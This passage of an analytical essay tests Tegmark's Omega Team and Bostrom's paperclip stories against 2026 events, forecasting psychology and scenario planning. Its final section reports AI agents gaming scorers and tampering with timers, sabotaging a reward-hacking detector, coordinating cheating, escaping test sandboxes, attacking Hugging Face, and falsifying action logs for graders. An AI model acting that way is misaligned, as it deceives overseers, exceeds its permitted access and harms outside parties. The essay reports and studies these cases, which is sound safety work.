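Anthropic also earned its money in public. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) describes an October filing in which the company disclosed its revenue, losses and product risks, including the risk that human reviewers can't keep up with its AI agents. The Omegas hide their computers in "green data centers" that belong to shell companies, whereas Anthropic's filing shows that it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, as *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports. A company that publishes its accounts could still keep its best model to itself,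 but it can't hide that it exists or what business it is in.

In the story, share prices around the world keep falling, and the Omegas' companies mostly stay off the stock market so that shareholders can't object to their spending on community projects. Anthropic instead chose to go public, pricing its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at more than $1.4 trillion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. The same article describes OpenAI and Google as Anthropic's competitors and credits much of the company's growth in 2026 to Claude Code, its AI programming tool.

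| Element of the plot | By December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI programs well enough to be worth a fortune | Happened | Milwaukee Sun on the growth that Claude Code brought |
| AI generates the images for a whole film | Happened | Inquisitr on the December release |
| AI dubs voices into other languages | Happened | Thompson on ElevenLabs in 2023 |
| AI tailors lessons to each student | Happened | Thompson on Khan Academy in 2023 |
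| An AI business takes in over $100 million a day | Happened | The Straits Times on Anthropic's third quarter |
| AI-made shows become more popular than Hollywood's | Not happened | Lang on the Chinese flop |
| The leading team keeps its AI and its profits secret | Not happened | Franzen on Anthropic's public filing |
| One team has no serious rivals | Not happened | Milwaukee Sun on competition from OpenAI and Google |
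| AI goes from subhuman to superhuman in a weekend | Not happened | Thompson, whose notes put GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023 |
| One hidden owner controls many apparently unrelated companies | Not checkable | Thompson, whose copy of the story has lawyers conceal the owner |

The last row can't be checked because the Omegas hide so well. If lawyers concealed a common owner as well as they do in the story, outsiders would see many successful companies with no apparent connection, which is also what they would see if there were no common owner.

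A reader who counts only the four technical products at the top of the table will find that all four have happened. Adding secrecy, a single leader and the weekend takeoff makes it four out of seven. Of all ten elements in the table, five have happened, four have not, and nobody can check the remaining one.

These totals depend heavily on who writes the list. A skeptic could add three elements: the AI stays off the internet, the leading AI companies avoid the stock market, and an alliance of companies does most of the work of governments. None of these has happened, so the score would fall to five out of 12 checkable elements. An admirer could raise it again by counting each dubbed language as a separate element.

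The elements also differ in importance. Without AI dubbing, the Omegas could still have taken over the world by hiring actors. They could hardly have done it without secrecy, because their chief executive expects powerful governments to do almost anything, including kidnapping, to stop them or steal their code. The Omegas use the products that now exist to make money and win trust, but they need the missing elements to go from a successful company to a world government.

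How much credit Tegmark deserves for the products depends on what other people expected in 2017. Machines that translate speech had been common in science fiction for decades, so he deserves little credit for predicting dubbing. An AI business with revenue of $185 million a day would probably have surprised more people. He doesn't deserve much blame for the missing elements, since he gave no date and "not happened" means only that they had not happened by December 2026.

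### Finding the paperclips in the present

The same exercise is much shorter for the paperclip maximizer. Bostrom's 2003 version has a superintelligence, a final goal of making paperclips, and an Earth full of paperclip factories. None of these exists, so readers can find a match only by looking for something more general, such as an AI that pursues a convenient target at the expense of what people want.

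Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) retells Bostrom's story, acknowledges that readers could dismiss it as academic, and then says that misaligned AI has become a problem "far sooner than expected". Its main example is YouTube, which used AI to recommend videos, aiming to maximize viewing time.

The design ethicist Tristan Harris (2017) had gone further in *The End Game of AI*, a talk at Stanford. After describing the worry about a runaway paperclip maximizer, he said that it had "basically already happened", because companies had built AI that steered the thoughts of two billion people and called it a news feed. Harris said that Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, believed he had programmed the system to make the world more open and connected, but that in practice this meant showing people whatever engaged them, so the system learned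 to capture attention.

Suppose viewers watch one video for an average of eight minutes and are glad they did, but watch another for 40 minutes and wish they hadn't. A program that ranks videos only by expected viewing time will recommend the second. The popular version of the paperclip story illustrates this kind of failure.

Harris keeps the AI and its badly chosen target, but drops the superintelligence and the conquest of the Earth. He tries to find a counterpart for the AI's growing power, saying that attention brings in money, which buys more computers, which make the system better at capturing attention. But the company's managers buy the computers, and they can change how the program ranks videos whenever they like, whereas Bostrom's machine would resist any such change. Harris also gives no measurement to support his claim that the system steers what two billion people think.

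Two science fiction writers instead saw corporations as the maximizer. Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. There are no paperclips in it, but Loukides (2023), in *Strawberry Fields Forever*, repeats a description of the strawberry picker as Musk's version of Bostrom's AI.

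Chiang used to find it odd that these machines could solve problems beyond any human but never consider whether what they were doing was a good idea. Then it occurred to him that people were already surrounded by machines with this defect, and that "we just call them corporations". The people who run a company may be able to reflect on what it does, but he thinks capitalism doesn't reward them for it. One of his examples is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars. It persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans, then deducted the payments from their earnings.

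Chiang thinks people in Silicon Valley imagined a ruthless AI because their own companies succeed by being ruthless. In his view their fear is probably sincere, but it is evidence about them and not about AI. He is not saying that Musk's prediction came true.

Charles Stross (2018) is more literal than Chiang in *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a talk he gave the month Chiang's essay came out. "We already have paperclip maximizers", he said, and described corporations as very old, very slow AIs. They have different goals, such as making cars, brewing beer or selling insurance, but all of them need revenue to avoid bankruptcy. Stross explicitly borrows the idea of instrumental convergence, with money in place of electricity and steel. A Boing Boing (2017) post praised the talk and counted its own author, along with Chiang and Stross, among those who see corporations as slow AIs.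 Mishra (2025) took up the idea in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* and called it "at once simple and profound".

Stross admits that the comparison fails in some ways. Real companies have several aims at once, he says, including whatever their current bosses want, and governments regulate them. He accuses the car industry and the businesses around it of killing about one and a quarter million people a year in accidents, but he also explains that regulators made cars much safer, with seat belts and crumple zones. Regulation often fails, in his view, because industries capture the regulators or because technology moves too fast for the law. Still, a company that regulators can sometimes correct is very different from a maximizer that nobody can correct. The typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, now lasts less than 20 years, according to Stross, while Bostrom's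 machine would plan to survive much longer.

### What the metaphor adds and what it drops

There is a good case for reading the story this way. Bostrom told Ford that the paperclips stand in for a wider category of failures, so he can hardly object when readers replace them with something else. People can also study a corporation or a news feed without waiting for a superintelligence. And a comparison that persuades people to regulate a harmful company is useful even if nobody ever builds a dangerous AI.

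The comparison with corporations also helps answer Pinker's old objection that it is absurd to think a brilliant AI would ignore what people meant. A company can ignore what people want even though all its employees know what that is. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made this point about Facebook in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He wrote that Facebook "knows" people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, because it consists of people who know it, but has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

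Alexander wrote this in a reply to Chiang. He agreed that companies and future AI systems may resemble each other, since both pursue a goal without regard for everything else people value, but he rejected using the resemblance as evidence that the fear of AI is mistaken. He pointed out that fusion power plants would work much like stars, yet nobody concludes that stars are the *real* fusion plants and that people will never build any. He also thought Chiang had the history wrong, because the worry came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and technology billionaires took it up later.

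Several of Alexander's readers thought he had misunderstood Chiang's essay. One argued that Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and using AI only as a comparison, so the essay didn't count against the danger of AI. Another suggested worrying about both. But Chiang does say that sincere fears needn't "reflect a real threat", and he says superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could just as well be a harmless mathematician. So Alexander was right to treat the essay as partly about AI, though in his post he didn't answer Chiang's argument about superintelligence.

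His objection applies equally to anyone who takes the resemblance as confirmation. If corporations behave badly in pursuit of profit, it is somewhat more believable that an artificial agent could too. But we can't infer from this whether developers will build a superintelligence with a bad goal, or whether people could stop it.

Stross says that people invented this slow kind of AI sometime between 1553 and 1844. If the paperclip story is about corporations, it was already true at least 159 years before Bostrom published it, so it can't count as a forecast that came true. Readers who say "it has already happened" are therefore judging that the story describes something well, which is no reason to credit Bostrom with foresight.

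In an essay on his website New Cartographies, the writer Nicholas Carr argued that the story of the paperclip maximizer becomes compelling "when viewed not as a thought experiment but as a fable". In his reading, humanity is the maximizer and AI is the paperclip, because people are "madly harvesting the world's resources" to improve AI. *Is AI the Paperclip?* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes the essay's central passage.

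Years earlier, when his book *The Glass Cage* was new, Carr had written that talk of AI as the greatest threat to humanity left him "yawning". The New Atlantis reported that he thought a computer takeover was possible but not probable. He could still hold that opinion, because his fable doesn't require AI to take over anything. It is about how people behave, which readers can judge for themselves.

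The scale of the spending gives Carr's fable some force. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic alone has made spending commitments of nearly $900 billion. But the paperclips in Bostrom's story are worthless to everyone except the machine, whereas customers paid Anthropic $17 billion in three months for something they evidently wanted. People can also change their minds about AI, while a paperclip maximizer can't change its goal. The Straits Times says investors are increasingly nervous about the sums involved, and Milwaukee Sun mentions a "dramatic backlash" at the polls. Carr's comparison would fit best if people kept building data centers long after they stopped getting anything useful from them.

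### A route nobody expects

The technical writer Tom Johnson (2026) read *Life 3.0* with an AI book club nearly nine years after it came out. In *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'*, he found the book a bit dated but its main questions still highly relevant. He compared the Omega Team story with the one that opens *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, rather than with the news. In both stories, he wrote, an AI takeover "takes a subtle, economic path you wouldn't expect".

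Johnson draws a comparison with the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to many experts, and they saw its purpose only later. In the same way, someone who saw a new company doing small online tasks, or selling cartoons for 49 cents, would have no reason to think of world domination.

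This lesson depends on almost nothing in the table. It doesn't matter to Johnson whether the money comes from cartoons or programming tools, or whether the first website is Mechanical Turk or TaskRabbit. The lesson also fits Tegmark's remark that people are "pretty clueless" about what will happen. If they are, it is strange to look for a close match between the plot and the news, since a real takeover would probably not follow a route Tegmark already published in a bestseller.

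The lesson is harder to test for the same reason. Almost any profitable and apparently harmless use of AI could be an early step on an unexpected path, and its harmlessness would not be evidence for or against the idea. The word "economic" narrows this down a little, since a takeover that began with a military attack would not fit.

Johnson's conclusion that "AI is too clever" for people to see the danger coming doesn't quite fit the prelude, where nobody suspects the Omegas, who are human. It fits Tegmark's later version better, in which Prometheus escapes and takes over by itself.

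## Whether a detailed story makes its outcome seem likely

Johnson took a general lesson from the Omega Team story without its details, such as the cartoons and online tasks. Other readers may find that hard. On one view, a story told in enough detail works as a forecast whatever its author says about it, because people come to expect what they can picture clearly. On the opposite view, readers can think an event possible but improbable, as they do with most thrillers. Experiments are needed to find out how likely a detailed story seems to readers, because probability theory only determines how likely the story can actually be.

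### The arithmetic of a long plot

A *conjunction* is a claim that several things are all true, for example that Prometheus makes a fortune from online tasks and that its makers then take over the world. A conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

B happens in every future where A and B both happen, and it may also happen in some where A doesn't. Judging "A and B" more probable than B alone is therefore a mistake, called the *conjunction fallacy*.

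In a plot, later events usually depend on earlier ones. The chance of the whole plot is the chance of the first event, times the chance of the next one given the first, and so on to the end. If there are ten steps and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole plot is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. With 20 such steps it would be about 1%. A reader could find every page convincing and still be reading about something that almost certainly won't happen.

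The Omega Team story easily has ten steps, and Tegmark says that one of them, keeping Prometheus confined, would probably fail. If that step has a 10% chance of succeeding and each of the other nine has an 80% chance, the whole plot has a chance of 0.8⁹ × 0.1, or about 1.3%.

The paperclip story is much shorter, but one detail can lower a story's probability as much as ten steps do. Hardly any of the mistakes that programmers could make in designing a goal would lead to paperclips in particular.

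### Many plots with the same ending

Defenders of the stories can accept all of this arithmetic. A detailed account of how someone will lose a house key is almost certainly wrong, yet people lose keys all the time. Someone who tells a story about an AI takeover usually cares about the takeover, and the plot is only one way of getting there. If no two of the possible plots can both happen, their chances add up:

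P(takeover) = P(plot 1) + P(plot 2) + … + P(plot n)

Thirty plots with a 1% chance each would make the takeover 30% likely, although anyone who bet on a particular plot would probably lose.

Chapter 4 of *Life 3.0* partly follows this pattern. Prometheus might escape through a widower's laptop, a film file or a puzzle in the credits, and only one of these has to work. Making paperclips is similarly interchangeable with other worthless goals. If there were 2,000 such goals, each with one chance in 100,000 of ending up in the first superintelligence, the chance that it would have one of them would be 2%.

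The strength of this reply depends on whether the plots overlap and which premises they share. If two independent escape routes each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%, not 60%, because sometimes both would work. A shared premise matters more. All the plots in which Prometheus becomes superhuman within days need a fast takeoff. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 5%, the chance of a takeover that depends on one can't be more than 5%, however many plots a writer invents. This is why Hanson's doubts about Tegmark's premise were a more serious objection than a flaw in the film business would have been.

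The formula also needs a probability for each plot, and small errors add up. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns about this way of overestimating. Suppose there are 40 routes to a disaster and each really has a 0.1% chance, for a total of 4%. A writer who gives each one 1%, because that sounds cautious, will get 40%.

### How stages can make an estimate too low

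The opposite mistake is to split an event into so many stages that it looks nearly impossible. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver described six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee, and put Trump's chance at 2%. By late March 2016, prediction markets put it at about 75%, and Trump won the nomination. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky treated Silver's article as a clear example of this mistake, which he had once called the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy".

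One upset can't refute a 2% estimate, and Yudkowsky admitted that it was too late to disagree in advance. He criticizes the method behind the estimate. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes him as saying that the main problem is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. For each stage, they should imagine that all the earlier stages have happened and ask what they would believe then.

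An average chance of about 52% at each of six stages gives an overall chance of 2%. But a candidate who has survived five stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought. His chances might be, to use invented figures, 52% at the first stage and then 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 90%. The product is about 20%, ten times Silver's estimate, although the first stage is no easier than before.

Many people hesitate to assign probabilities as high as 90% to the later stages of a forecast. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that when markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination, this implied something like an 80% chance that he would get enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Those figures might have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. The entry adds that readers who know about the conjunction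 fallacy may find multiple-stage arguments especially persuasive.

A critic could make this mistake with the Omega Team when estimating whether voters around the world would accept government by an alliance of companies. That seems very unlikely on its own, but by that stage the companies already make the best products, run the most trusted news channels and have an adviser far more intelligent than any politician. The critic should estimate the voters' reaction in that world. Some stages are also optional. The team could have started with computer games instead of Mechanical Turk, so a critic who multiplies by the chance of success on Mechanical Turk has estimated the chance of Tegmark's exact plot, not of a takeover.

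### What happens when people estimate

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiments on this question in 1983. In one, they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events that might happen the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The second event is just one way for the first to happen, but the students gave it a higher probability, 3.1% on average against 2.2%. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they would an ordinary average.)

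Professionals did no better. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The averages were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. The forecasters also gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices.

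None of these forecasters contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of a question. The Polish result could also have arisen because the first group hadn't thought of an invasion, and would have raised its estimate of a break in relations if someone had mentioned one. In that case the first group's estimate was too low, and the scenario gave the second group useful information. Tegmark could likewise say that his story may draw attention to a risk readers had overlooked.

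This explanation doesn't work when the same person sees both versions. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr. F., a man chosen at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% chose it. When the man over 55 was instead a different person, Mr. G., only 29% made the error. The students seem to have been responding to the link between age and heart attacks.

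People also made this error when money was at stake. In another experiment, students could win $25 if the sequence of colors they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the beginning, so it could win only if the shorter one did. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, whose share of green was closer to the die's.

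Adding a motive had a similar effect in a story about a businessman under police investigation. When the students read that he might have killed an employee, 23% ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. When they read that he might have killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% did. From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a cause or motive tends to make an event seem more likely if it explains the event well, seems fairly likely itself, and wouldn't have occurred to people immediately.

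By those criteria, the two AI stories should affect readers differently. The Omegas' online earnings explain how a small team could become powerful, sound fairly believable and would not occur to most people. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't sound likely at all, so that detail may make the danger seem more remote. Tornberg evidently reacted that way, calling the example "nonsensical".

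A story can make an outcome seem more likely while people still consider it improbable. The Polish scenario tripled the forecasters' estimate but left it below half a percent.

Rewording the question can also greatly reduce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked instead how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. The share making the error fell to 11% when they also asked how many of the men were over 55. This rewording is hard to apply to an AI takeover, because there is no set of comparable worlds to count.

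Psychologists have argued about how much of the error the wording explains. Much of the dispute is about Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem, which describes the personality of an imaginary woman named Linda. Many people who read the description think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig argued that the error disappears when people count cases, and that much of it comes from ambiguous wording. He and Kahneman agreed to test this together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects*).

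Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues closely replicated their study with 1,032 participants. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. People still made the error about Linda, and ambiguous wording did not explain it. They did not make it about a second character, James, so the error depends on the material. Because the replication used descriptions of people rather than scenarios about the future, it is only indirect evidence about the Polish experiment.

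### Imagining one future, or many

The estimates above came from people who read a sentence or two, whereas readers of a novel or a prelude imagine events at length. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event makes people think it more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record.

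Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference. He concluded that an event seems more likely when it comes to mind easily, even if nobody has worked out how it would happen. In 1982, Gregory and colleagues found that imagination could also affect behavior. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

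It is unclear how far this applies to stories about AI. A Carter win, a Ford win and a bowl game were familiar possibilities a few months away, and students could easily lean either way. A reader who thinks superintelligence is impossible might enjoy Tegmark's prelude and still think so. The lack of an effect on estimates of the football record also suggests that imagining an outcome doesn't raise every related estimate.

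The political psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a test closer to Tegmark's fourth chapter. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected experts' forecasts for almost 20 years and put some of the experts through a scenario exercise. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes the part about whether Canada would break up. At first, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added to 100%, as they should. Then Tetlock divided the outcomes into more specific stories, involving separatist election victories, the result of a referendum, economic downturns and different levels of hostility. When the experts gave a probability to each story, the total rose to an average of 158%.

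Tetlock called experts who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories "foxes", and those who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but they did worse than hedgehogs in the exercise, where their totals averaged 209%. *Mind Wide Open*, a post that first appeared on Econlib, adds that foxes who specialized in the topic were the most vulnerable, and that the exercise made people raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. It quotes Tetlock's explanation that, as the stories grow vivid, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

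Asking people to adjust their numbers to add up to 100% doesn't correct the error. Suppose an expert first gives a breakup of Canada a 10% chance and a united Canada 90%. The expert then considers eight ways Canada could break up and gives each 8%, or 64% in total, while keeping a united Canada at 90%. The total is now 154%. Dividing everything by 1.54 brings it back to 100%, but the chance of a breakup is still about 42%, four times the original figure. In Tetlock's exercise, the adjustment left the foxes no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

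It is mathematically correct to defend a story by saying that it represents many routes to its outcome, but when people list the routes and estimate the probability of each, their estimates tend to add up to too much. On this evidence, a reader who tried to put a probability on every version in chapter 4 of Tegmark's *Life 3.0* might be misled more than one who had read only the prelude. However, Tetlock's experts had to give numbers, and most readers of the book never do.

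Other studies of scenarios found no general bias toward confidence. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran full-day workshops in which transportation experts judged highways, ports and other investments for the next 30 years. Each expert studied one scenario in detail, then heard about the others. In one workshop, 198 of 285 judgments changed, but average confidence barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale from 0 to 1. In two earlier experiments, scenarios made business students less confident and psychology students more confident.

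Phadnis and colleagues measured the experts' confidence in their advice, not how likely they thought the scenarios were. The workshops also had no control group. But they found that an expert who had studied a single scenario became more favorable to investments that would be useful in it. If stories about AI work the same way, someone who reads about a secret takeover might want more spending on computer security without deciding that a takeover is probable.

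No published experiment appears to have tested whether either AI story makes its outcome seem more likely. Researchers could run a fairly simple test by giving one group the Omega Team story, another a short statement that a company might use AI to take over the world, and a third an unrelated text. They could then ask everyone how likely such a takeover is within, say, 30 years. To detect the conjunction fallacy, they would also need to ask about the plot's particular route, because a reader commits the fallacy by rating that route as more likely than a takeover by any route.

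### What AI risk writers already knew

Yudkowsky wrote about this problem ten years before *Life 3.0*. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, he described the bets on the colored die and the question about Poland. His follow-up, *Burdensome Details*, appeared on September 20, 2007. It begins with a line that Tversky and Kahneman had also quoted, from Gilbert and Sullivan's *The Mikado*, about adding "corroborative detail" to an unconvincing story. One of its examples is a 1981 experiment in which 68% of people thought President Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers.

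Besides the arithmetic, he advised that each extra detail should *feel* as though it is pushing the probability of a claim toward zero. This summary of his advice comes from *[SEQ RERUN] Burdensome Details*, part of a later series in which LessWrong members went through his old essays in order. A reader who followed the advice would become more doubtful with every price and clock time in Tegmark's prelude.

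The next month, Yudkowsky applied a related warning directly to AI. He began *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* by complaining that more than half the time he tried to introduce advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. According to the summary posted with a later rerun of the essay, he objected that authors invent and select events to suit a story, so those events are not a representative sample of anything in the real world, and a person who learns from them will get a distorted picture.

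This also applies to stories that support Yudkowsky's conclusions. Tegmark let the Omegas succeed on Mechanical Turk because the plot required it, so their success is not evidence that a real team would succeed. Readers can instead use the reasoning Tegmark gives for a step as evidence, since they can check it without the story. Yudkowsky evidently didn't think his warning ruled out all storytelling, since he and Soares included a detailed takeover story in their 2025 book.

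Bostrom's remark about "good-story bias" shows that he had also noticed the danger, though he was thinking of plots with heroes and setbacks, which the paperclip maximizer lacks. Garfinkel later criticized "toy thought experiments" for lacking detail, but adding detail can lead readers into the conjunction fallacy, so a writer who tries to avoid one problem can easily run into the other.

### Scenarios without probabilities

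*Scenario planning* means imagining several different futures and preparing for all of them, often without giving any of them a probability. Phadnis and colleagues recount that government agencies in the United States and France began using it in the 1950s. The oil company Shell was the first business reported to have used it, in the late 1960s, and others took notice when Shell responded well to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. According to *Scenario planning*, a LessWrong post on the method, companies adopted it to replace planning in which everyone had to believe in a single "Official Future", not to replace careful forecasting.

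Planners can learn from a scenario without knowing how likely it is. Suppose a port could build either a terminal useful only if trade with Asia grows, or a road useful in all four of the port's scenarios. The road may be the better choice even if nobody can estimate the chance of growth. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026) recommends testing strategies against several scenarios in this way, though it says scenario planning is seldom enough on its own. The experts in Phadnis and colleagues' study also preferred more flexible investments after their workshops.

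Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* defends scenario planning using the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who suggested judging an imagined event by how surprised a person would be if it happened. Unlike probabilities, degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total. Someone might be unsurprised if Canada stayed together and equally unsurprised if it broke up. On this account, a total of 158% would be a mistake only because Tetlock asked for probabilities, and planners should instead ask how plausible a future is.

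That would suit Tegmark, who wanted readers to consider extreme outcomes and said he had no idea which would occur. But how plausible a disaster seems doesn't settle how much people should spend on the precautions he recommends. The right amount depends on whether the chance of a disaster is 2% or 0.002%, even if it wouldn't surprise anyone very much in either case.

Some academics also doubt that scenario planners avoid prediction. *Comparing Political Futures* says that scenario planning only "ostensibly side-steps" the debate about whether social scientists can predict events, by declaring that it offers possible futures and not forecasts. Planners still have to choose a few futures from countless possible ones, which they can hardly do without some idea of what is likely. The LessWrong post reports that some planning guides advise choosing scenarios of roughly equal probability, or at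 least avoiding ones that differ by a factor of ten. A set of three might have chances of 25%, 35% and 40%. A reader who knew this convention could reasonably think Tegmark gave the Omega Team story a substantial chance.

The defenders' best reply is that forecasts of rare events are poor too. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* reviews expert judgment, statistical models and prediction markets, and finds basic weaknesses in all of them. It compares them with scenario planning, which doesn't try to forecast, and finds problems there too.

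Other researchers have tried to combine scenario planning with forecasting. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes a method in which planners imagine several futures and forecasters then assign numerical probabilities to particular events. For the Omega Team story, forecasters could leave out the takeover and estimate the probability of something much easier to check, such as whether an AI will earn $1 million in a day from online tasks by a given year.

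## Which claims inside the stories can be tested, and how they have fared

An AI that earned $1 million in a day from online tasks would match the Omega Team story, but it would be weak evidence that AI could take over the world. How much a match matters depends on which part of the story it matches. The author could replace *surface details*, such as paperclips and Mechanical Turk, without weakening the argument. *Mechanisms*, such as an AI that speeds up AI research, drive the plot. The *final outcome* is how the plot ends.

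| Layer | Paperclip maximizer | Omega Team story |
|---|---|---|
| Surface details | Paperclips and factories | Mechanical Turk, cartoons, the seven slogans |
| Mechanisms | An AI ends up with a goal its designers did not intend, gathers resources and resists correction | AI speeds up AI research, and one team keeps its AI secret and stays far ahead |
| Final outcome | Factories cover the Earth and spread into space | One small group controls the world |

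Bostrom's argument depends on the mechanisms, and he could have left paperclips out of his 2014 book without weakening it. An online argument map, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sets out premises of the book, including orthogonality, instrumental convergence, and the claim that an early superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on Earth, including people, under its control. In the map, the conclusion is only that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. If AI systems always adopted the goals their designers intended, the argument would lose most of its force.

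Tegmark's case depends instead on the Omegas having an AI that improves faster than rivals can catch up, and on hiding it until nobody can stop them. How they make money matters much less. In the prelude, they consider music, books, inventions and the stock market as well as games and films, and any of these might have paid for the rest of the plan.

The final outcomes have not happened, but we can't learn much from that yet, because in both stories they depend on a superintelligence, which nobody has built. The mechanisms are easier to test, because weaker systems may already show some of them.

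### Whether trained systems do what nobody intended

The simplest way to test the paperclip story's main mechanism is to look for *reward hacking*, in which an AI gets a high score in training or testing in a way its designers did not intend.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, or about 30%. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program. Instead, it searched the scoring software for the correct answer, returned that, and interfered with the timer. On a larger set of tasks, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR suggested that the rate was higher on the first set partly because o3 could see how its work would be scored. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such a solution was what the user intended, it answered no every time, so it had not simply misunderstood the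 request.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported on how cheating learned in training can spread to other behavior. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. In another version, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared.

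Training can give a model tendencies that its designers never chose, as Yudkowsky's reading of the paperclip story requires. But the researchers removed most of the problem by changing a few words in the instructions, whereas Bostrom's machine would have resisted any such change.

A much larger incident happened in 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Some of the tasks mistakenly had no legitimate solution. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated in August and found that more than 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorized message board inside an internal store of software packages and used it to coordinate their cheating. Hundreds broke out of their test environments, took over outside cloud computers, and used them to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents also falsified records of their actions because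 they expected an automated grader to read them.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in a September interview that the agents often did things because they might be useful in general, such as working hard to get better internet access, and not as part of a specific plan to cheat. She summarized their attitude as "we should increase our capabilities, our knowledge, our freedom of action". This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. The number of agents also fits Bostrom's remark in the 2003 paper that copying an artificial mind would cost almost nothing, so such minds could quickly exist in great numbers.

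Tegmark thought Prometheus would probably try to escape if it could achieve its goal faster outside, so the incident is relevant to his story as well. His Omegas are more careful than OpenAI was. They use a simulated computer called Pandora's Box to run the programs that Prometheus writes for Mechanical Turk. When a program transcribes a recording, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out. The team then erases the box's memory, so the program can't learn from one job to the next. The ExploitGym agents, in contrast, could leave each other messages.

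None of this shows that any AI has had a single fixed final goal. An agent with such a goal would pursue it in every setting, refuse any trade that left it with less of what it wanted, and resist attempts to replace the goal. Developers could test for each of these behaviors. For example, if they suspected an agent cared only about high scores, they could give it unscored work, or retrain it and see whether the old behavior returned.

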